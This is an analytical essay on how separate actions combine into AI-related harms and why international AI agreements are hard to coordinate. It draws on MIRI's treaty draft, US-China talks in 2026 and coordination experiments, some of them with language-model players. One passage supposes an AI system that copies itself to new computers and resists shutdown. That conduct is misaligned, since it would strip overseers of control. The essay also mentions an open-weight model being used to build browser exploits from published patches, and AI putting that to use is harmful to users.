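The most dangerous act determines everyone's harm only if other people cannot protect themselves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think society can do much to protect itself. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely only on making models safe or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They also expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in AI. They therefore favour a broad set of defences and call resilience the most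 neglected.

Resilience can mean stopping more attacks or limiting the damage from those that succeed, and the difference matters for single-actor harms. Suppose a defence stops 99% of attacks. After 100 independent attacks, there is a 63% chance that at least one has succeeded. If one success could destroy civilization, the defence only delays that outcome. But if separate networks and good backups confine each success to one company, the same 100 attacks will damage one company on average. The total harm then grows with the number of successful attacks, and no single attacker can harm everyone.

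The best evidence for resilience comes from the lag between closed and open-weight models. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders can also use the open-weight model once it arrives.

But someone still has to fix each vulnerability, and the fix has to reach users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman et al., 2026) studies the days or weeks between those two steps. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to do this for six Firefox releases. The model produced working attacks that needed one click from the victim, for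 roughly $1,000 each.

Kapoor and colleagues' own view that organizations change slowly helps explain why attacks like this can outpace defences. If they are right, hospitals and power companies will be slow to install fixes, while a lone attacker with a downloaded model has no organization to change. The Firefox attacks show that defenders have to become faster, but they are still a weak argument against resilience, because developers could shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. Protection against a new pathogen is much harder to speed up, since a vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured before it reaches billions of people. The premise that others cannot block the effects is therefore more convincing for biology than for software.

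### Undoing the damage

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) classifies attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as the work of a single agent with a direct route to harm, in which a malicious person gets help from a capable model and releases a weapon that kills people. Unlike most weapons, a contagious pathogen keeps spreading after the attacker has been arrested or has changed their mind, so one release can be enough.

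An AI system beyond human control could be harder to stop than an epidemic. It might copy itself to new computers and deliberately resist attempts to shut it down, whereas a virus spreads without planning. Epidemics have a long historical record, but this argument about AI rests on what such a system could do, because no AI system has yet put itself permanently beyond human control.

People can usually recover from a cyberattack by disconnecting the affected machines, restoring the data from backups and repairing the flaw. But they cannot bring back patients who died while a hospital's systems were down or make stolen secrets secret again. Grey and Segerie reserve the word "existential" for disasters from which humanity could never recover its full potential. They class an attack that cripples a country's financial system as catastrophic, along with the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed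 50 to 100 million people. Humanity's recovery does not help the victims, but it lets the survivors learn from the disaster and prepare for the next one.

A company can recover from a cyberattack in a week, but if a model with published weights made the attack possible, that model remains available to the next attacker. Cyberattacks with open-weight models may therefore cause a long series of recoverable losses that together become very large.

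### Four severe risks and their rules

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over the five years to late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. If governments and companies take no new measures, the experts expect the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. The table classifies the last four by aggregation rule, which is the way separate actions combine into harm. It leaves out dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, because they could lead to harm by many routes and so have no single aggregation rule. The classification follows from the definitions the experts rated, but the experts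 did not make it.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with practical measures | How actions combine into harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Best-shot for a contagious pathogen, nearer summation for recoverable cyberattacks |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | Summation if gradual, best-shot if one group seizes power |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | At least two competitors create the pressure |
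| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | Summation |

The study counted more than $100 billion in losses or more than a million deaths as a catastrophe, so these percentages are not estimates of an irreversible disaster. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, one of which required 800 million deaths, gave figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The experts' uncertainty is also too large to support the exact order of the four risks. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks covers both a pathogen released by one person and a series of expensive hacks, so it is not the probability of a single-actor catastrophe.

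### Harms that accumulate

Public knowledge suffers when so much of what people read is false or machine-made that they can no longer tell what to believe. Grey and Segerie call this epistemic erosion and point out that such harms do not require any single AI system to behave badly. One false article does little damage. Under summation, each publisher that improves its standards reduces the harm by its own share, even if others refuse to follow. A large platform's share is much bigger than a small website's because it reaches far more people, and the damage may speed up once general trust is low, but no single publisher can ruin everyone's information.

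People may lose influence over their societies in a similar way. Saeri and colleagues describe an argument that power is widely distributed today because economies, states and cultures need human labour, thought and consent. Workers can strike, customers can go elsewhere and citizens can vote. If AI does more of the work, these checks become weaker. Each company that replaces its staff keeps all of the savings but bears only a small part of the wider loss, so it has a free rider's incentive to replace them. The harm would come from many such decisions, not from one dangerous person whom the police could arrest.

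A harm that accumulates slowly can still be permanent. Experts in the study described power centralization as self-reinforcing, because the organizations that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it. Many small decisions could make one group so powerful that it no longer needs anyone else's cooperation. That group could then do serious harm alone, even if everyone else showed restraint.

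### Races and wars

A race needs at least two competitors, so when there are exactly two, either can end it by withdrawing. But the one that withdraws gives up the prize, and the other may go on building a dangerous system at a slower pace. If one of five competitors withdraws, the race continues among the other four.

Saeri and colleagues define competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. Competition supplies the motive, as in Polborn's model, but the harm itself may need only one developer, since a single developer can release an unsafe system. Grey and Segerie accordingly treat races as making other risks worse. On that view, the 16.6% for competitive dynamics partly overlaps with the figures for other risks, and an agreement to slow the race would help by making each developer less likely to cause a disaster.

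A war also takes two sides, but one side can start it, and the other can avoid fighting only by giving in. The need for a second party therefore gives the attacked country little protection. That country has more influence over escalation, because many wars become catastrophic through a series of retaliations, and either government can decline to retaliate. If a first strike could destroy the other side's ability to respond, as in Bostrom's example, the attack would be a single-actor harm.

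## Benefits that need every party to join

A country that fears a first strike can try to agree with its rival that neither will prepare one. The agreement protects nobody until both countries accept it, so its value is a unanimity benefit. Let aᵢ be 1 if party i joins and 0 if it stays out, and let b be what the benefit is worth. With n required parties, the amount they get is

B = b × min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

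The benefit B equals b if every party joins and zero if even one does not. This is the weakest-link rule for parties that can only join or stay out.

### The chance that everyone joins

If party i joins with probability qᵢ and the parties decide independently, the chance of getting the benefit is

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If each party is independently 90% likely to join, the chance that all of them join is 81% with two parties, 59% with five and 35% with ten. For ten parties to have a 90% chance of all joining, each must be about 99% likely to join.

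Governments rarely decide independently. However likely each one is to join, they are most likely to all join when the same events would sway everyone. If five governments are each 90% likely to join, and a serious accident would persuade either all of them or none, then all five join 90% of the time. The worst case is when each government has its own objection and no two objections ever arise together. The 10% chances of refusal then add up, so all five would join only half the time, and ten governments would never all join.

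Each party can also promise to join on condition that all the others do, so nobody risks contributing alone, which was the main worry in the weakest-link game. The promise does not help with a party that sees no benefit in the agreement or one that refuses in order to get better terms.

### One act or one refusal

Safety from a single-actor harm also follows a minimum rule, and the chance of a year without a catastrophe is also a product of separate chances. One party can destroy safety by acting, just as one party can prevent a unanimity benefit by refusing to join. If nobody does anything, safety continues, but a unanimity benefit does not exist until every party has joined.

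A refusal is easier to reverse than a catastrophe. If five parties are each 90% likely to join and can make three independent attempts, there is a 93% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. This estimate is optimistic, because a government that refuses one year usually has the same reasons the next year. The parties must also stay in the agreement. If each of the five has a 2% chance of withdrawing in any year, the agreement has a 36% chance of surviving ten years.

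Honest mistakes can block a good agreement, just as they can cause a harmful act in the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five governments, with the same random errors as the actors in that example, consider a joint step whose true value is +1. Each government approves the step if its own estimate is positive, which happens 84% of the time. Because all five must approve, the outcome depends on the most pessimistic estimate rather than the most optimistic one. All five approve only 42% of the time, so the step fails 58% of the time, as often as the harmful action went ahead when any of the five actors could act alone.

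Unanimity protects the parties from bad agreements. If the joint step were worth −1, all five would approve it only once in 10,000 times. If each party instead approved any step it estimated to be worth more than −1, the good step would pass 89% of the time and the bad one 3% of the time. Shared information also helps a good step to pass, because parties that make similar errors are more likely to agree. If any two parties' errors have a correlation of 0.5, all five approve the good step about 59% of the time.

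### A halt that has to cover the world

The most detailed proposal of this kind for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The halt would last until developers can build such a system safely, which might take decades.

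The United States and China would lead the coalition. Its members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could legally repeat that run. Members would find the AI chips that already exist, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Members would also restrict research into better training methods, since these can make up for fewer chips.

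Scher and colleagues write that a halt of this kind "must extend to all countries", because other developers will carry on if only the cautious ones stop. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. The six-month estimate dates from November 2025 and may now be too high, since the best Chinese model was about three months behind in December 2026.

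The two governments also need each other's participation because each would expect the other to hide chips. Neither would give up its own projects without a way to check that the other had done the same, so a verification system that only one of them accepted would not support a limit on either.

A neutral mediator can also need every party to take part. Suppose three armed groups are fighting over a port, and an AI mediator finds terms that all three would prefer to more fighting. If one group rejects the terms because it believes the system favours its rivals, the other two cannot safely disarm. But the mediator could still settle a debt between two of the groups without the third. Whether a settlement needs every party depends on its terms and on whether a party left out can undermine it.

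### Which parties are required

In an essay about countries that stay outside the treaty, the MIRI Technical Governance Team writes that "Partial adoption is not a deal-breaker." This can be reconciled with the position of Scher and colleagues, who belong to the same team, by distinguishing coverage from consent. The limits have to reach every country where someone could build superintelligence, but not every government has to agree to them. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to be strong enough to bring in other potential developers or suppress their work.

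Whose consent is necessary, then? An actor is a required party if its absence would remove most or all of an arrangement's value. Write V for the value when everyone joins and V₋ᵢ for the value when only actor i stays out. The share of the value that depends on actor i is

(V − V₋ᵢ) / V

An actor is a required party if more than half of the benefit would be lost without it. Suppose a complete halt would last 20 years and its value is proportional to its length. If everyone but China joined, a Chinese company might catch up in six months, and the halt would lose more than 97% of its value, so China is clearly a required party. A country with few chips and no way to get more might barely reduce the value by staying out.

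Some countries matter to a coalition because of what they could sell to outsiders. The MIRI team lists Taiwan and the Netherlands as key participants alongside the two largest powers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their smallest features. The coalition would lose little if the Netherlands stayed out and sold no machines to outsiders, but it could lose almost everything if the Netherlands supplied a rival programme. Whether the coalition needs a country to join therefore depends on what that country would do outside the agreement, which is hard to predict.

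The parties that must agree might also be people instead of states. In *An easy coordination problem*, Grace (2026) asks why coordination should be so hard when Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei are all in the race and all say that AI endangers humanity. Grace counts the leader of China among the other necessary people and doubts that anyone has tried seriously enough to persuade them. This fairly challenges the idea that coordination needs the whole world's consent, but the list is probably too short. Amazon, which none of the four runs, makes the best American open-weight model, and the head of a company cannot bind a successor or a competitor. Even with only five people, each 90% likely to agree and deciding independently, the chance that all of them would agree is 59%.

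Arrangements that need most parties but not all of them are much easier to achieve. If each of ten parties independently has a 90% chance of joining, all ten join 35% of the time, at least nine join 74% of the time and at least eight join 93% of the time. These figures treat the parties as interchangeable, but they aren't in MIRI's treaty. If China and the United States must both join, along with any six of the other eight countries, the chance of success is 78%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the two required countries, so extra diplomatic effort is probably more useful there than in the other eight.

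Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to changes made after the treaty takes effect. Only the United States and China would sit on its Executive Council at first, because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties must approve each change. In the example with noisy estimates, a good step passes 71% of the time when it needs two approvals and 42% of the time when it needs five. In an emergency, the coalition's technical body could lower the training limits at once, and the change would stand for 30 days unless the council objected, so a silent or undecided council member could not block it.

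### Chip control as a substitute for consent

The coalition would not need a country's consent if it could keep that country from getting enough chips. The supply chain makes this plausible for most countries. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the chips, and TSMC makes them in a couple of plants with ASML's machines. Three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. The MIRI team concludes that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, no outside country could realistically produce the most advanced AI hardware. Chips that outsiders already own would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

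That argument assumes that China has already joined, and the record of chip controls against China itself is discouraging. The commentary *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips held by Chinese companies and the Chinese military at $10 billion. At the 2025 price, $10 billion would buy about 320,000 H100s, though smuggled chips may well cost more. In mid-November 2026, the US Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, where they had been able to rent computing power without importing chips.

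China can also make its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could buy under licence, because they were trying to develop their own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he thought the companies were probably many years behind. That may be true of the chips, but Chinese developers have kept their models within months of the best public ones. The controls have made progress more expensive for China, but its consent is still necessary.

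Better training methods could weaken chip control everywhere. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, and a few months later it would fall below 10²², where the treaty requires no approval or monitoring. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) alone brought a sevenfold saving, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

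Scher and colleagues want to restrict research for this reason. Their treaty would forbid citizens of member countries from helping with banned research anywhere in the world, but it would not directly bind scientists from other countries. The MIRI team replies that a country with few chips would need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage, but acknowledges that a few experts who moved there could shorten that time. As the number of chips needed falls, countries that once had too few to matter become required parties. Chip control is therefore better as a way to give the coalition time to win their consent than as a permanent substitute for it.

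### What partial verification is worth

Scher and colleagues reject voluntary monitoring, in which chip owners decide whether to register. Some owners would refuse, and those who did register would still suspect one another of hiding chips. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so monitoring most chips is not enough. In a world with ten million advanced chips, monitoring 99% would leave 100,000 outside the system, more than the estimated capacity of the large Huawei data centre described earlier.

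This is a good argument if one hidden project could cause an irreversible catastrophe. But if each developer poses a separate risk, partial verification has some value. If two of five developers with independent risks of 2% a year agree to stop, and can verify that both have stopped, the combined annual risk falls from 9.6% to 5.9%, even though the other three continue.

The MIRI team warns that partial adoption could increase the risk, because the most careful countries would slow down while the reckless ones raced ahead. Suppose the three developers outside the agreement hire the laid-off researchers and move faster, doubling each one's risk to 4%. The joint risk is then 11.5%, higher than before anyone stopped. Whether a partial agreement helps depends on how outsiders respond, so members would need some way to keep their researchers and chips from moving abroad.

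Scher and colleagues want a halt lasting decades, but they accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race. By their figures, a pause by the United States and China alone would last about two years, which would still be valuable if researchers made real progress on safety in that time. The benefit of their treaty is therefore closer to a threshold good with a few indispensable members than to a pure unanimity benefit.

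### The US-China talks of 2026

MIRI's treaty depends most on the United States and China, which agreed to something much smaller in 2026. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" for exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that China's State Council confirmed both. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement called it AI.

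The public statements did not settle how the channel would work. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) noted that they did not define an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that it was unclear what kind of notice each country would give the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

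Bessent described the plans in more detail on 10 November. The two countries would also share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plans included no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

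An incident channel is a unanimity benefit with only two required parties. If each is 90% likely to use it honestly, there is an 81% chance that both will, and no third country can veto it. Part of its value does not depend on both parties using it. A Chinese warning about an AI system that had escaped its developer's control would help the United States even if the United States had never sent one. The channel could also keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But it would not prevent the accident or let either government find a project that the other wants to hide.

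MIRI's plan has a gradual version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, and the channel could be one such step. The later steps would need many more countries, and the US government has ruled out that direction. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

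Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering major military operations, a much narrower promise. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Neither Xinhua's account nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks mentions a working incident channel.

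The military understanding may still be useful, because each government can keep people in charge of its own weapons without the other's consent, and doing so reduces the chance that a software error starts a war. But to rely on its rival's restraint, a government needs evidence that a person made the decision to fire, and an outside observer cannot get that from seeing a missile launch. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

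## What experiments show about groups that depend on their weakest member

A government willing to keep an agreement may still stay out because it doubts that the others will keep it. Economists have studied the harm this doubt does by having people, mostly students, play simple games for money. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared the three aggregation rules. Theory predicts the least free riding under weakest-link and the most under best-shot. The results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules when players moved in turn. When players chose at the same time, they still got part of the way to the best outcome. But these groups had only two members, and larger groups in later experiments did much worse.

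### The minimum-effort game

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) designed the best-known test of the weakest-link rule. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort, without talking to the others. The payoff table that Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, reprint in their survey of such experiments amounts to this formula, in dollars per round:

payoff = 0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

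If everyone picks 7, each player earns $1.30, and if everyone picks 1, each earns $0.70. A player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 earns only $0.10. A player who goes one step below everyone else saves 10 cents of effort but loses 20 cents of benefit, so the only reason to pick a low number is the fear that someone else will.

That fear was enough to keep the large groups from coordinating on a high number. In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest number was 1 in every round after the third. But when the same two people played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs reached 7. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) compiles results from several studies that used versions of this game. The table gives the share of groups whose lowest number in the fifth round was 7, the best outcome, or 1, the worst.

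| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

As in the earlier three-player example, a larger group requires more confidence in each member. For a player choosing between 7 and 1, picking 7 earns 60 cents more if everyone else picks 7 and 60 cents less if anyone picks 1. With one partner, 7 is therefore the better choice if the partner is more than 50% likely to pick it. With fourteen others who decide independently, each must be more than 95% likely to pick it.

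Pairs also benefit from playing together repeatedly. A player can pick 7 in the first round, accept a loss, and hope their partner sees the result and follows. Van Huyck and colleagues found that players who changed partners every round did not reach the best outcome the way fixed pairs did.

### What restores high effort

Weber tried to build large groups out of successful small ones. Two people played first, and others joined, nearly always one at a time, until there were twelve. In nine sessions the newcomers had seen the results of every earlier round. Three of these groups still had a lowest number of 7 when they reached full size, and two more kept theirs at 3 or above for at least two rounds. The other four ended at 1. All five groups that started with twelve people fell to 1. All three groups whose newcomers had not seen the earlier rounds also fell to 1, before they had more than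 eight members.

Growth therefore helps only if newcomers know that the group has succeeded so far, and even then it often fails. The evidence is also statistically weak because there were so few groups. When Weber counted each group as one observation, the grown groups' advantage over groups that started large was only marginally significant. In one session, the players began to expect the lowest number to fall by one whenever somebody joined, and several lowered their own numbers in advance. In a related experiment, Weber let four people decide how fast their groups should grow. All four grew them too fast, and effort dropped. Two of them started again more slowly and built groups of twelve with lowest numbers of 6 and 7.

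Groups that have already failed need a different remedy. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, set up "firms" of four employees, each of whom chose an effort E of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. With a bonus rate B, an employee earned

200 − 5E + B × (lowest effort in the firm)

in a laboratory currency worth a fifth of a cent per unit. The bonus rate was 6 at first, so an employee who went from 0 to 10 hours lost 50 units if the others did not follow and gained only 10 if they all did. By the tenth round, the lowest effort was zero in 45 of the 58 firms. Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in most firms. Of the 38 firms that were at zero and got a raise, 27 had climbed above zero ten rounds later, and in 15 of them all four employees were working 40 hours. Firms without a raise did not improve.

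The biggest raise worked no better than the smaller ones. Of the failing firms, 8 of 14 reached full effort with a bonus of 8 or 10, but only 7 of 24 did so with a bonus of 14. This is surprising because the biggest raise should have made the first step much less risky. An employee needs each colleague to be 94% likely to follow with a bonus of 6, 85% with 8, and 71% with 14. Brandts and Cooper conclude that a raise works mainly as a signal for everyone to move at once. Part of the improvement also lasted after they cut the bonus from 14 back to 6. By contrast, the large groups of Van Huyck and colleagues chose high numbers when extra effort was free, but fell back when it became costly again.

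The employees could see all four effort levels after each round. In a related study, Brandts and Cooper found that firms recovered much less often when employees saw only the lowest level. This is a reason to design treaty monitoring to reveal which governments have complied as well as whether any have cheated. A government that has complied can then show the others that it is not holding the group back.

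Communication also helps, even when it isn't binding. Devetag and Ortmann describe a minimum-effort experiment in which players could announce the number they intended to pick, and groups then reached the best outcome quickly. In other experiments, players had to pay a fee or win an auction to take part, which completely eliminated coordination failure. Someone who pays to enter probably expects the group to do well, and the other players know this. Communication doesn't work reliably, though. Weber cites two studies in which large groups had trouble even after communicating.

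In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (2017), Yang, Xu and colleagues let players leave their groups and let groups merge, in a game where larger groups could earn more. Large groups with high effort came to dominate most of the communities. Forming groups by choice works well when members can manage without the people they leave behind, but it doesn't help when the reluctant player is a required party, as China is for MIRI's treaty.

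### Avoiding a shared catastrophe

Milinski and colleagues (2008) studied a threshold good rather than a pure weakest-link one. Six players received €40 each and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost everything with 90%, 50% or 10% probability, depending on the version.

A player who pays an equal share keeps €20 if the group reaches the target. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) recount in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that no group reached the target at 10%, which is not a failure because players keep more on average when nobody pays. At 90%, only half the groups reached it, although success was worth five times as much as paying nothing. Abou Chakra and Traulsen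 (2012) note in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* that most groups missed the target by a small margin, so their members paid most of the amount needed for protection but got no protection.

No single player in this game was indispensable, because if one gave nothing, the other five could still reach the target by paying €24 each. This matters because some people do not respond to persuasion. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a game experiment in which communication improved outcomes because cooperative players kept investing after their group had fallen behind. The real free riders did not change their behavior, and under a weakest-link rule, one of them would have been enough to make the group fail.

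Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players do not know the exact threshold for catastrophe. When the threshold was known, groups were almost certain to avoid catastrophe. They did better than the players in Milinski and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because they could first propose a target and pledge contributions. Uncertainty about the catastrophe's severity made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when the location of the threshold was uncertain.

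A variation on the €120 game shows why the target's location matters. Suppose missing the target means certain loss, and a player has €20 left. If the target is known and the group is €1 short, paying that euro saves the player €20. Now suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere between €100 and €140, and the group has almost reached the top of that range. Another euro reduces the chance of catastrophe by one fortieth, which is worth only 50 cents to the player. If the range is €115 to €125, the same euro is worth €2. The incentive to complete the fund disappears once the range is more than €20 wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derived a similar dividing line from theory, and their experiments strongly supported it.

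Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews this work and reports that an uncertain threshold makes catastrophe almost certain in the laboratory, but that players still contribute more than they would with no threshold.

### Experiments with AI agents

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight language models in groups of ten. In its minimum-effort game, each player chose an effort from 0 to 10 and earned twice the group's lowest effort, minus their own effort. This was the easiest of six games for the models, whose play was close to the best outcome 64% of the time, compared with 2.4% in a standard public goods game. Human groups of that size usually end up with low effort in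 minimum-effort games.

The AI players may rely on one another more readily because they are copies of the same model. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested whether copies can coordinate in a single round without communicating. Pairs often coordinated well, especially when they had to make the same choice, but teams were far less reliable.

Huynh and colleagues ran the €120 game with five commercial models and found that models can cooperate out of habit rather than in response to danger. Four of the five paid about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four also paid when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money. Groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target, and almost every player paid exactly 2 units per round. Qwen3-235B also paid 2 units round after round but usually paid nothing in the last one, and its groups reached the target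 in only 2% of games. Groups of one Qwen player and five Gemini players reached it in 11 of 30 games.

A government that used AI agents to carry out an agreement could therefore learn little from tests in which every agent was a copy of the same model. Claude Haiku 4.5 groups paid slightly more than they had to, which could make up for a Qwen player's missing payment. A safety margin offers similar protection in any threshold arrangement, but no margin is possible when the benefit depends on every party cooperating.

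### From students to states and companies

The subjects in these experiments had little at stake. In Brandts and Cooper's study, they earned about $26 in Cleveland and €21 in Barcelona. Governments have far more to lose, which might make them try harder to coordinate or make them less willing to take the first risk. The experiments also excluded most of the tools that governments and companies use to build trust, such as long negotiations, contracts and inspections. Devetag and Ortmann conclude from the many successful remedies that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it.

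Their optimism depends on the players having no private reason to defect. In the minimum-effort game, a player gains nothing when others work harder than the minimum. In an AI race, a company that cuts corners while its rivals are careful may win the market, as in Polborn's model, so the problem is no longer only a lack of trust. Promises also become less informative. Devetag and Ortmann discuss two-player games in which a player who takes the safe option earns more if the other takes the risky one. Each player therefore benefits from convincing the other that they will take the risk, whether or not they will, and experiments suggest that talk helps less in these games. A government that secretly plans to continue an AI project likewise has reason to promise a halt.

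States also keep secret what cooperation would cost them. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, model two countries that try to keep weapons from a common enemy, who will get them from whichever country guards them less well. Each country knows only its own costs. Fearing that the other's costs are high, each spends less than it would like, so even the best equilibrium is inefficient. In one version of their example, the public good averages a third of its maximum level, but would average half if both countries reported their costs truthfully and matched the level preferred by the one with higher costs. The countries have no reason to lie in this model because neither gains when the other is badly protected, but rival AI powers might gain from each other's poor protection and so have a reason to lie.

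The results for pairs are the most encouraging for AI, since an agreement between the United States and China has only two indispensable members. But those pairs learned to trust each other over several rounds, and a failed round cost them less than a dollar. Elections and other changes of leadership bring in new players who may not share the trust their predecessors built. Uninformed newcomers created the same problem in Weber's experiments.

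The threshold experiments are a poorer match for AI, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous. Barrett told Climate Central that scientists can never reduce the uncertainty about climate thresholds to nearly zero, and there is even less evidence about where the thresholds for AI lie. A treaty can replace the unknown threshold with a known limit, such as the 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft. This would make violations easier to define, but would not recreate the incentive that players had in the experiments. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when a known threshold separates safety from disaster, "nature herself enforces an agreement". A training run slightly above a treaty limit would probably cause no disaster, so the other members would have to enforce the limit themselves.

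## The bargaining power of the last party to join

A government that trusts its partners may still refuse an agreement it would benefit from, because refusing can get it better terms. Holdout power is the bargaining power a party has when the agreement can't go ahead without it.

A party may refuse to join because the agreement would harm it, or because it is using this power to demand a larger share of the gains. Suppose four countries would together gain 130 from an agreement, and a fifth would lose 30 by joining. The fifth has good reason to refuse until the others offer at least 30 to compensate it. If joining would cost it 150, no payment could leave all five better off, and the agreement ought to fail. But if the fifth country would gain 20 on the terms offered and refuses because it hopes for 60, it is holding out. *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem* (Miceli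 and Segerson, 2011) uses Steven Shavell's terms for the two kinds of refusal, calling a party that would lose by joining an "honest" holdout and one that wants a larger gain a "strategic" holdout. Outsiders often cannot tell them apart, since a strategic holdout has good reason to claim that joining would hurt it.

### An agreement worth 100

Suppose five countries can share a surplus of 100, but only if all of them join. Each of the first four to sign also spends 10, perhaps by closing a laboratory, and recovers it only if the agreement takes effect. The fifth country then offers to sign in return for 99. The other four would get 0.25 each, which is better than losing 10. Even if the fifth country demanded 130, they would do better to accept and lose 7.5 each than to let the agreement fail. Countries that foresee such demands will all want to sign last, and perhaps none will sign first.

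The agreement can fail even if the last country cannot dictate terms. Miceli and Segerson study a developer who buys plots of land one at a time and splits the gain from each deal evenly with the seller. Sales are final, and a plot is worth less to the developer than to its owner unless the developer gets every plot. Similarly, one of the five countries could organize the agreement and sign up the other four in turn. The organizer would pay each partner on signing and, if a later partner refused, lose 10 for every earlier signature.

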